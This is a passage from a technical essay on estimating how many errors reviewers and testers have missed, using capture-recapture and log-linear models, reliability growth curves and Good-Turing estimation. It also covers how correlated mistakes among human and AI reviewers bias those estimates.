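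*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applies the estimator outside software, to literature searches in which a program suggests papers and people judge whether they are relevant. The estimate helps reviewers decide when they have found enough relevant papers to stop, and it performed well in simulations on several datasets. This problem is easier than estimating how many errors reviewers read and overlooked, because most of the missing papers are ones nobody has read yet.

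### Tests on software inspections

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs brought capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992, when they applied it to design documents. Inspectors searched each document separately before meeting to discuss it. The researchers assumed that inspectors could differ in their ability to find defects, but that all defects were equally easy to find. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but this is weak evidence because inspectors have no direct knowledge of what they missed.

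Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tested the method by planting 38 spelling and grammar errors in a text and asking people to find them. The same kind of model gave estimates that were too low. Wohlin and colleagues then separated the errors found by more than 40% of reviewers from those found by fewer, and made an estimate for each group. The combined estimate was closer to 38 but still too low. Putting all errors found by exactly one person in their own group made the estimate too high. The correction therefore depends on choosing a good dividing line, which takes experience with similar reviews.

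Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) were the first to test capture-recapture models on software documents with known defects, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. They concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues repeated and extended the analysis in a longer paper, first published in 2000.

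The data came from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Software professionals searched for defects in four requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Two were NASA specifications for satellite ground support software, and the others described a cash machine and a parking garage. The researchers changed the documents slightly between experiments and counted each of the eight versions separately. Each version had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The defects were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or found later in development.

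To study smaller teams, Briand and colleagues formed every possible group of two to six inspectors from those who had read each document. Six inspectors, for example, make 20 teams of three. The researchers applied six estimators to what each team found and treated a median error of more than 20% as unacceptable. The table gives the median errors of the three estimators whose results varied least in small teams.

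| What can vary | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither inspectors nor defects (maximum likelihood) | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors only (maximum likelihood) | −45% | −34% |
| Defects only (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

Chao's estimators were closer on average but sometimes far too high. The largest estimate was four times the true total for a team of two and 15 times for a team of three. With four or more inspectors, the models that allow some defects to be easier to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Also allowing some inspectors to be better at finding defects made little difference, perhaps because they were all experienced professionals from the same organization. Briand and colleagues recommended the model in which only defects vary, using the jackknife estimator for teams of four or more, with Chao's estimator as an alternative for five or more.

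Even a 20% error is serious. If inspectors have found 24 of 30 defects, an estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, which implies that they missed none. The evidence for a minimum of four inspectors also comes from just four documents. The many teams don't make up for this, because they share the same inspectors and defects.

Since the errors were mostly in one direction, Briand and colleagues tried correcting them with a multiplier based on the other documents. For teams of two, this increased the variance of the jackknife estimates 3.7 times. After the correction, estimates that had been much too low were usually still too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

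The results for whole teams show how badly some estimates failed. Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, lists 16 inspections from the same NASA experiments, with slightly different defect counts, and applies the model that lets only inspectors vary. These are the four inspections from 1994 in which six people each read the document in their usual way:

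| Document | Defects | Found | Estimated total | Actually missed | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 30 | 20 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| Parking garage | 28 | 17 | 21 | 11 | 4 |
| NASA A | 18 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| NASA B | 15 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Across all 16 inspections, the teams missed 99 defects, but the estimates totaled only 15. The model was exactly right twice, both times because the inspectors had found every defect. It never overestimated, even though half the teams had instructions to read from different perspectives, which could have reduced their overlap.

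An alternative to these models, the detection profile method, sorts the defects by how many inspectors found them, fits a falling curve and extends it to estimate how many nobody found. This method was also unreliable. In Padberg's comparison, its estimates for the NASA documents ranged from 61% too low to 113% too high. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) proposes a rule for choosing between an improved version of the curve and a capture-recapture estimate. The rule avoided extreme errors on the paper's data but was no more accurate on average.

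Larger studies have not settled which estimator is best. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that the field needed more practical experience. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates produced* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and found that sample-coverage estimators did better. These use the proportion of finds that appear only once, an idea from Good-Turing estimation. *Estimating the number of components with defects*, by Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues, counted faulty software components instead of individual defects, and reported that capture-recapture and curve-fitting methods worked quite well for deciding whether to release a product.

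Such decisions don't always need an accurate total. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that re-inspects any document in which inspectors have found less than 57% of the defects. If inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects, an estimated total of 24 is 20% too low, but the company still correctly decides not to re-inspect. In their simulations with two inspectors, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than never re-inspecting, which was the usual practice. But the rule fails when the estimate is much too low, as it was for the first NASA document in 1994, where six inspectors had found a third of the defects and the estimate implied that they had found them all.

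## What if reviewers miss the same errors?

The overlap estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors, even if they never confer. A short derivation shows by how much.

### The covariance formula

Suppose the first reviewer finds error i with probability pᵢ and the second finds it with probability qᵢ. Let E[p] and E[q] be the averages of these probabilities over all N errors. The first list should then contain about a = N × E[p] errors and the second about b = N × E[q]. If the reviewers work separately, both find error i with probability pᵢqᵢ, so the lists should have about c = N × E[pq] errors in common. With many errors, the overlap estimate ab/c therefore approaches

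N × E[p]E[q] / E[pq].

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when errors that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. Substituting E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p, q) gives

N / (1 + Cov(p, q) / (E[p]E[q])).

Suppose a text has 200 errors, 100 of them easy to find and 100 hard. Each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding any easy error and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each finds about 100 errors, and about 82 of those are the same (81 easy and 1 hard). The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122. Together the reviewers have found 118, so the estimate implies that they missed about 4 errors, when they actually missed 82.

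The bias disappears if either reviewer is equally likely to find every error, because the covariance is then zero however much the other's chances vary.

If reviewers divide the work, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Suppose half of the 200 errors are in the figures and half are in the text. One reviewer finds 90% of the errors in the figures and 10% of those in the text, and the other does the reverse. Each still finds about 100 errors, but only 18 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 556. The reviewers have found 182 errors and missed 18, but the formula gives 374 missed errors. The review is much better than in the previous example, but the estimate is just as useless. Estimating the figures and text separately would correct the error, since each estimate would be 90 × 10 / 9 = 100.

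### Programs that fail together

Software engineers encountered the same problem with N-version programming, a method meant to make software more reliable. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs are unlikely to fail independently, even when the teams writing them have no contact. For each input, let d be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over inputs, this is the square of the mean of d plus the variance of d. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means every input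 is equally difficult.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers, with errors in place of inputs and misses in place of failures. In the example with easy and hard errors, each reviewer misses half of the errors on average, so independent reviewers would both miss 25%. The variance of 0.16 raises that to 41%, or the 82 errors above. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues) extends the theory to fault-finding methods. When two methods differ, a covariance replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative, and then the methods share fewer misses than independent ones would.

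In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In the 1980s, they asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides whether radar signals show an incoming missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

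About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so classes the students took together don't explain them.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three programming languages by AI systems from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language or the AI system did not remove the correlation.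 Even so, taking the majority answer from three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Likewise, a second reviewer can catch many more errors even when the overlap between the two reviewers' lists is a poor guide to how many errors remain.

### A test with 150 known errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports how many known errors AI reviewers found. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them in a fresh session and found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4, another company's model, found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65.

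The overlap formula, applied here to Song's counts, gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total. It therefore predicts 17 missed errors, when there were 65. Chapman's version of the formula gives a 95% interval of about 89 to 115, far below the actual total of 150. Independent reviewers with the same recall would have had only about 24 errors in common, rather than 35.

The estimate is even worse for two sessions of the same model. In two further runs, Claude found 37 and 29 errors. 21 errors were on both lists, so the runs found 45 in total. The formula gives a total of 51, which implies 6 missed errors, but the true number was 105.

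Adding a third model didn't reveal the problem either. The reviews that found 56 and 64 errors had found 85 different errors between them, and adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised that to 87. Gemini found 29% of all the errors on average in reviews of this kind, so a reviewer that was equally thorough but independent of the first two would have found about 19 of the 65 errors they missed. Someone who didn't know the true total might have taken the two new finds as a sign that few errors were left.

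Some of this dependence may come from the scoring. A program matched comments to planted errors by line number and keyword, and Song did not check the results by hand. If a description made an error hard to match, both reviewers could appear to have missed it. Claude also wrote many of its comments on the Korean material in English, which may have lowered its score. The records of Claude's reviews do not include its original output, so Song treats them as unverified.

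Both models were better at finding factual errors than at noticing that something would fail in a real setting. Based on a rough calculation from Song's averages for the five types of error, such differences between types account for only about a third of the excess overlap. Making a separate estimate for each type would therefore leave most of the bias.

A correction for dependence is easy to write down. The odds ratio compares the odds that the second reviewer finds an error the first found with the odds that the second finds an error the first missed. If this ratio is θ, then

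missed errors = θ × (a − c)(b − c) / c.

The overlap formula assumes that θ is 1. In Song's data, θ was 3.7 for the two different models and 17 for the two runs of the same model. But calculating θ requires the number of errors that both reviewers missed, which is what the formula is meant to estimate. A company could measure θ on planted errors and apply that value to real work, if it had reason to think that the same kinds of errors are hard to catch in both.

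### How often do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

Many developers use panels of language models to judge other models' answers, on the theory that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

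9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be on items where people reasonably disagree, since Kohli deliberately included many that divided the annotators. But similar results on a task where models choose the better of two responses suggest that ambiguous sentences aren't the whole explanation.

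*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for whether the same company had made them. This agreement matters when a second model checks an answer by working out its own, because a shared wrong answer then looks like confirmation. The 60% figure can't be used in the covariance formula, because it doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question.

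The correlations were also positive when AI reviewers searched research papers for errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers. Across all pairs drawn from six reviewers or groups of reviewers, the correlation between which errors one detected and which the other did ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

A correlation r between two reviewers with recalls R₁ and R₂ changes the overlap estimate to

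N / (1 + r√[(1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) / (R₁R₂)]).

If r is 0.3 and each reviewer finds 30% of the errors, the estimated total is 41% too low. If each finds 80%, the total is only 7% too low, but the estimated number of missed errors still has a large relative error because few are missed. With 100 errors, for example, the two reviewers together miss about 9, while the formula predicts about 2.

### Reviewers with different methods

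The obvious remedy is to choose reviewers who are unlikely to miss the same errors. Two systems from Zubeldia and colleagues' study are a useful test because each was best at finding different types of error. Skepthical, which the researchers built, looks up cited papers and compares them with the author's claims. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, wrote short programs to check the numbers but never looked up a cited paper. The correlation between their detections was 0.27 overall but only about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers.

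The table applies the overlap formula to these systems and to Song's reviewers. The figures for Skepthical and Claude Code are approximate because they come from published recalls and correlations. The news example comes from a smaller experiment in which Song's models checked claims in 12 articles, with each model's three reviews pooled.

| Reviewers | Known errors | Found by at least one | Missed by both | Predicted missed |
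|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, two sessions | 150 | 45 | 105 | 6 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 150 | 85 | 65 | 17 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, news articles | 43 | 37 | 6 | 3 |
| Skepthical and Claude Code, all errors | 177 | 146 | 31 | 9 |
| Skepthical and Claude Code, citations only | 45 | 27 | 18 | 15 |

All five predictions are too low, but the one for citation errors is close. That may be partly luck, because the two systems had only about six citation errors in common. With five in common, the formula would have predicted 22 missed errors, and with seven it would have predicted 10. The correlation is also low only for certain types of error. Across all types, the same two systems missed more than three times as many errors as the formula predicts.

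Pairing a person with a model may also reduce dependence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers' criticisms were similar in about 20% of pairs, compared with 5% to 8% for two people or for a person and an AI. But nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained. Reviewers who seldom raise the same points may be finding different real flaws among many, or raising different false alarms, and they could still miss the same errors.

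### Can a third reviewer measure the dependence?

With three reviewers, one can estimate how strongly two of them depend on each other. The third reviewer's list contains some errors that the other two both missed, so one can use it to calculate an odds ratio for them. Log-linear models use this idea. They describe the logarithm of each count as a sum of effects for reviewers and combinations of reviewers.

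Let n₁₁₀ be the number of errors that the first two reviewers found and the third missed, and so on. Seven of the eight counts are known, and n₀₀₀ is the number that everyone missed. A common log-linear model lets every pair of reviewers be dependent but assumes that the odds ratio between two of them is the same for errors the third found as for errors the third missed. This gives

n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁).

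Suppose the example of 100 easy and 100 hard errors had a third reviewer with the same abilities. On average, all three would find the same 73 errors, each pair would find 9 that the third misses, and each reviewer would find 9 that nobody else does. The formula gives 73 × 9³ / 9³ = 73 missed errors, which is exactly right. A model that treats the reviewers as independent would predict about one.

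This success depends on the mix of errors. Very different mixes would, on average, produce the same counts:

| Errors in the text | Found by one reviewer | Found by two | Found by all three | Found by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 that nobody could miss, 72 with a 50% chance of detection | 27 | 27 | 73 | 9 |
| 100 with a 90% chance, 100 with a 10% chance | 27 | 27 | 73 | 73 |
| about 102 with an 89% chance, 177 with a 5% chance | 27 | 27 | 73 | 152 |

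No statistical test on the reviewers' lists can distinguish between these explanations, because all three fit the lists perfectly, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Chao's lower bound, from the previous section, gives 9 and the log-linear model gives 73, and the difference comes entirely from their assumptions. The number could also be higher than 152, because adding a thousand errors that no reviewer could ever find would leave every observed count unchanged. More reviewers would rule out some mixes of errors, but they could never rule out a mix that includes those thousand.

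*Inspecções de software usando modelos de captura-recaptura na estimação de falhas*, by Alpizar-Jara, Infante and Martins, shows how much the choice of model can affect estimates with real inspectors. The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 27 students looked for 37 known faults in a taxi management system and together found 33. One model estimated a total of 47 faults, with an interval of 33 to 75. When the researchers sorted the students by how many faults they had found, the software chose another model and estimated 33, which would mean the students had missed none. In two of the sorted versions, the 95% interval ran from 33 to 33. Smaller groups of students gave estimates from 23 to 35.

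Both models let the chance of finding a fault change after one inspector has found it. Alpizar-Jara and colleagues suggest that a good fit could be a warning that inspectors have communicated. But a good fit could also reflect differences in inspectors' skill or in how hard the faults are to find, so the warning would need to be checked against how the inspection was done. The models also depend on the order of the inspectors, and people who inspect a document at the same time have no natural order.

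### Latent-class models

Capture-recapture counts only confirmed errors, but latent-class models can work with unconfirmed verdicts on whole outputs. They assume each output has a hidden true status, such as right or wrong, and each reviewer has a fixed chance of rejecting a wrong output and a fixed chance of rejecting a right one. A method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 starts with a guess about which outputs are wrong, uses that guess to estimate each reviewer's error rates, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

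With three reviewers, this model has seven unknowns: the share of outputs that are wrong and two rates for each reviewer. The verdicts also provide seven independent numbers, so the model usually has a solution. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns and only three numbers, so the data alone can't determine the answer.

The model assumes that reviewers' verdicts are independent given whether an output is correct. This assumption fails when some errors are harder to recognize than others. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that 100 of these are easy to recognize and 100 are hard. Three reviewers check every output. As before, each has a 90% chance of rejecting an easy error and a 10% chance of rejecting a hard one, and none ever rejects a correct output. On average, all three approve 873 outputs, including 73 wrong ones, so the residual error rate is 8.4%.

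Fitting the model to these verdicts gives an estimate of about 103 wrong outputs, with each reviewer catching 89% of them and rejecting about 1% of the correct ones. The fitted model reproduces all the counts exactly. But it classifies most of the hard wrong outputs as correct, and the reviewers' occasional catches of them as false alarms, so its estimate of the residual error rate is close to zero.

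Confirming the rejections would expose this mistake, because the supposed false alarms would turn out to be real errors. A model with a third class for hard errors could then describe the reviewers correctly, but three reviewers' verdicts aren't enough to estimate all its rates without further assumptions.

Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method on the panels of AI judges, and also tried giving more accurate judges more weight. Both were meant to improve the panels' verdicts, not to count missed errors. Even when the methods could use the correct answers, the best result closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

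## Can a falling discovery rate show how many errors remain?

If a team tests a program for weeks and finds many errors at first but few later, the obvious explanation is that few are left. Software reliability growth models use this idea to estimate the number remaining. They fit a curve to the cumulative number of errors found over time and extend it into the future, so they need only one dated list of errors and no comparison between reviewers.

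### Fitting a curve by hand

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest growth models in 1972. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that all of them are equally likely to cause a failure, and that programmers remove each fault after its first failure without adding new ones. If each fault causes failures at a rate φ, the program's failure rate before failure number i is, in the notation of Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*,

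φ(N − (i − 1)).

A program with 100 faults and a φ of 0.01 per hour fails about once an hour at first. After programmers remove 50 faults, it fails about once every two hours.

Goel and Okumoto's model, from 1979, describes the same process as a smooth curve. Malaiya (2020), in *Quantitative Cyber-Security*, explains its main assumption, which is that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number left. If a is the initial number of faults and b is the rate at which each one surfaces, the expected number found by time t is

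m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Lijo's model of a reviewer searching for errors has the same form, so the curve can apply to hours of reading as well as hours of testing.

Two observations are enough to fit it. Suppose testers have found 50 errors after one week and 75 after two. Let x = e^(−b), the share of errors that survive a week of testing. Then

a(1 − x) = 50 and a(1 − x²) = 75.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 + x = 1.5, so x = 0.5 and a = 100. Testers find half of the remaining errors each week, and 25 are left. In general, if they find n₁ errors in the first week and n₂ in the second, the estimated total is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

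This estimate is sensitive to chance. Testers who found 25 errors in the second week could easily have found 20 or 30. The estimated total would then have been 83 or 125, with 13 or 45 errors left. If they had found as many in the second week as in the first, the formula would have given no answer.

### Different curves through the same points

The choice of curve matters even more. Malaiya also describes a logarithmic model by Musa and Okumoto, which has a good record of prediction and in which the number found keeps growing as β₀ ln(1 + β₁t). Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, tried several other shapes, including a curve from biochemistry, at / (t + B). All three curves can pass exactly through 50 errors after one week and 75 after two:

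| Curve | Found by week 3 | By week 10 | By week 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Goel-Okumoto) | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Biochemical | 90 | 125 | 144 | 150 |
| Logarithmic | 92 | 148 | 231 | no limit |

The two curves' predictions for week 3 differ by about four errors, which is no more than ordinary chance variation, so another week of testing would hardly help to choose between them. Yet after week 2, 25 errors remain on the first curve and 75 on the second. The logarithmic curve can't hold forever, because a program has a finite number of faults. Malaiya notes that it applies only while the predicted number of finds is below the initial number of faults, which is what testers want to know.

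Experiments haven't settled which curve shape is right. Furia and colleagues ran automatic random tests on 42 modules written in the Eiffel programming language, with an average of almost two million test cases per session. They fitted nine types of curve to the number of faults found, including one that has the Goel-Okumoto curve as a special case. A cubic function of the logarithm of the number of tests, which has no ceiling, fitted best for 62% of the modules and was among the best two for 90%. But in tests of 38 Java modules, curves that level off usually fitted best. Even a curve that fits past finds well may not describe future ones.

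Malaiya applied the exponential model to a European Space Agency program with 33 known faults, 28 of which the tests had found. The estimated total kept rising as the tests found more faults, so early estimates were too low. Another model extrapolated from the share of the code that the tests had exercised. It estimated 36, 44 or 48 faults, depending on how Malaiya measured that share.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, recommend applying several models to a product and checking which has best predicted its recent failures. They report that this often gives accurate predictions of reliability, provided the tests resemble real use. The method is useful for checking near-term forecasts but much less so for estimating how many errors remain, because models with similar forecasts for next week can give different totals.

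### Errors too rare to affect the curve

Suppose that the program with 100 faults also has 5,000 others, each of which surfaces at a rate of 0.0001 per week, or about once in 190 years. Testers should find about one of these in the first two weeks, which would bring their count to 76 errors instead of 75. The exponential curve would then put the total at about 102 faults, when there are 5,100. Testers can't use the data to rule out the 5,000 extra faults, because those faults have almost no effect on it.

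Longer testing would reveal that something was wrong. By week 10, testers would have found nearly all of the original 100 faults, and the exponential model would predict no more than one further find, however long they continued. In the next ten weeks they would find about five. But that still wouldn't tell them how many were left, as the table shows for three different sets of extra faults:

| Extra faults | Rate of each per week | Found in weeks 1–2 | Found in weeks 11–20 | Left after week 20 |
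|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 41 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 490 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4,990 |

To distinguish these cases, testers would have to wait until the discovery rate fell noticeably. The rate takes about 16 months to halve in the first case and 133 years in the third.

Real programs contain faults this rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error once in about 5,000 years of running time. A single tester would almost certainly never see such a fault. If a million copies of the program ran continuously, each such fault would cause about 200 errors a year.

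Because frequent faults tend to surface first, each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They add that most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones. A repair that introduces a serious new fault can make a program much less reliable.

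Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies would take 114 years. To see whether growth models could shorten this, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers had recorded how the chance of failure fell as they removed bugs from six programs. They extended each program's trend until it reached the required level. For one program, this meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures already assume that the trend continues perfectly, so a better model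 wouldn't remove the need for so much testing.

Running without failure is not strong evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of another 9,000. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of successful testing. Anyone who claims such reliability after a short test is relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

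These arguments concern extreme requirements. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not always practical. Butler and Finelli's calculations also allow exceptions. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 1.3. A company that can tolerate one failure a month needs far less testing, but it still can't infer from a low failure rate that few faults remain.

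### The chance that the next error is new

The number of rare errors may be impossible to estimate, but the rate at which new ones appear is not. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German Enigma codes during the Second World War. It requires a record of every time an error appears, including repeats. If the record has n observations and s errors that appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation reveals a new error is

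s / n.

This is because an observation, if it had come last, would have revealed a new error only if that error appears nowhere else in the record. This is true of s of the n observations, so s/n is the share that would have revealed a new error.

The same result follows from the probabilities. Suppose each observation reveals at most one error, and reveals error i with probability pᵢ. The expected chance that the next observation reveals a new error is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all errors. The expected value of s/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is slightly larger, so s/n is a little too high on average. Statisticians call the quantity it estimates the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen.

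In the example with 5,000 rare faults, suppose that testers record errors for 20 weeks without fixing them. Each of the original 100 faults appears about 14 times, and about ten of the rare ones appear once. Dividing ten by 20 weeks gives 0.5 per week, which is the rate at which the remaining rare faults surface. With 50 extra faults instead of 5,000, about eight appear once, and the estimate is 0.41 per week, which is also correct. The method works in both cases because it estimates only this rate, not the number of faults left, which is about 4,990 in the first case and 41 in the second.

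The method needs repeated observations of the same errors. A single reviewer normally reports each error once, so s equals n and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next report will be of a new error. Large numbers of random tests or users provide the necessary repeats.

### Random testing and its blind spots

Security researchers often test software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to the insect's species.

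Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on a widely used image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate was therefore 447 / 63,600,000, or one new path per 142,000 inputs, which AFL tried in about a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes. The time since the last new path was a much less stable measure, because it could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within a minute.

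No input crashed the library during the week, so any behaviour that would crash it was still undiscovered. The estimated probability that the next input reveals new behaviour is therefore also an estimated upper bound on the probability that it causes a crash. After 24 hours this bound was about one in 1.3 million. Most new paths are harmless, so the true chance was probably much lower.

The bound covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the detection software can detect. Some programs ignore a file unless it begins with a particular code, so a fuzzer that never produces that code can't test how they process the rest of the file. The detection tool in this experiment finds faults in how a program uses memory, but it would not detect that an input had given a user someone else's access rights. The bound is also of little use for estimating what attackers will find, because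 they don't choose inputs at random. Malaiya points out that people searching for security flaws look for unusual cases and rare combinations.

In 1992 John Rushby objected to any extrapolation from software tests. Engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but a program may work on one input and fail on a nearly identical one. Böhme replies in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) that modern statistical methods don't assume smooth behaviour. This is a good answer for future inputs generated in the same way as the test inputs, since both come from the same population, but Rushby's objection still stands for other inputs.

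Many fuzzers also change how they generate inputs as they run, which Böhme calls adaptive sampling bias. When AFL finds an input that takes a new path, it keeps the input and makes variations on it, so nearby paths become easier to reach. Shortly before the six-hour mark, the number of paths found in the image library seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it then rose sharply to nearly 5,000 by 12 hours. An extrapolation from ten minutes of data predicted that the tests would exercise 71.7% of the code after a quarter of an hour, but they exercised 83.3%.

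Böhme found that these surges became smaller and rarer as testing continued, because the fuzzer made fewer discoveries that could change its behaviour. Human reviewers also adapt: one who finds a wrong unit in one table may then check the units in all of them, causing the discovery rate to jump after the work had seemed nearly clean.

### What users will encounter

A fuzzer's random inputs may differ greatly from what users do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same formula to reports from beta testers. If n is the number of times testers encountered a defect and s is the number of defects encountered exactly once, s/n estimates the chance that the next encounter involves a previously unseen defect. A defect on the sign-in page then counts for more than ten defects in an obscure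 menu, because more people encounter it.

They describe s/n as an upper bound, but this is true only on average. Suppose 100 people each try a program once, and all its defects are common except one that affects 1% of users. There is a 37% chance that nobody encounters the rare defect, which makes the estimate zero when the true risk is 1%. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one person does, which makes the estimate 1% when the true risk is zero. The estimate is very slightly too high when averaged over many trials, but a company runs only one trial before releasing a product.

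Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's simulations show the same problem. With 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of runs. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%. A company that wants a bound it can trust for a particular release has to add a safety margin, and the paper refers to mathematical results that provide one.

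The method also needs data that many companies don't keep. Public bug databases are unsuitable because people usually report a defect once, however many users encounter it. If every defect appears once, s/n is 100%. These databases also mix reports from different versions of a program. Automatic crash reports are better because they can show how many users each defect affected. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas had no such data and tested their method only on simulated defects.

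The estimate also depends on what counts as an observation. In the simulations, every observation is an encounter with a defect, but real users often encounter none. Suppose 10,000 sessions produce 500 encounters, and 20 defects appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is with a new defect is 20/500, or 4%, but the chance that the next session reveals a new defect is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Over 100 sessions, a user could have up to about an 18% chance of encountering a new defect.

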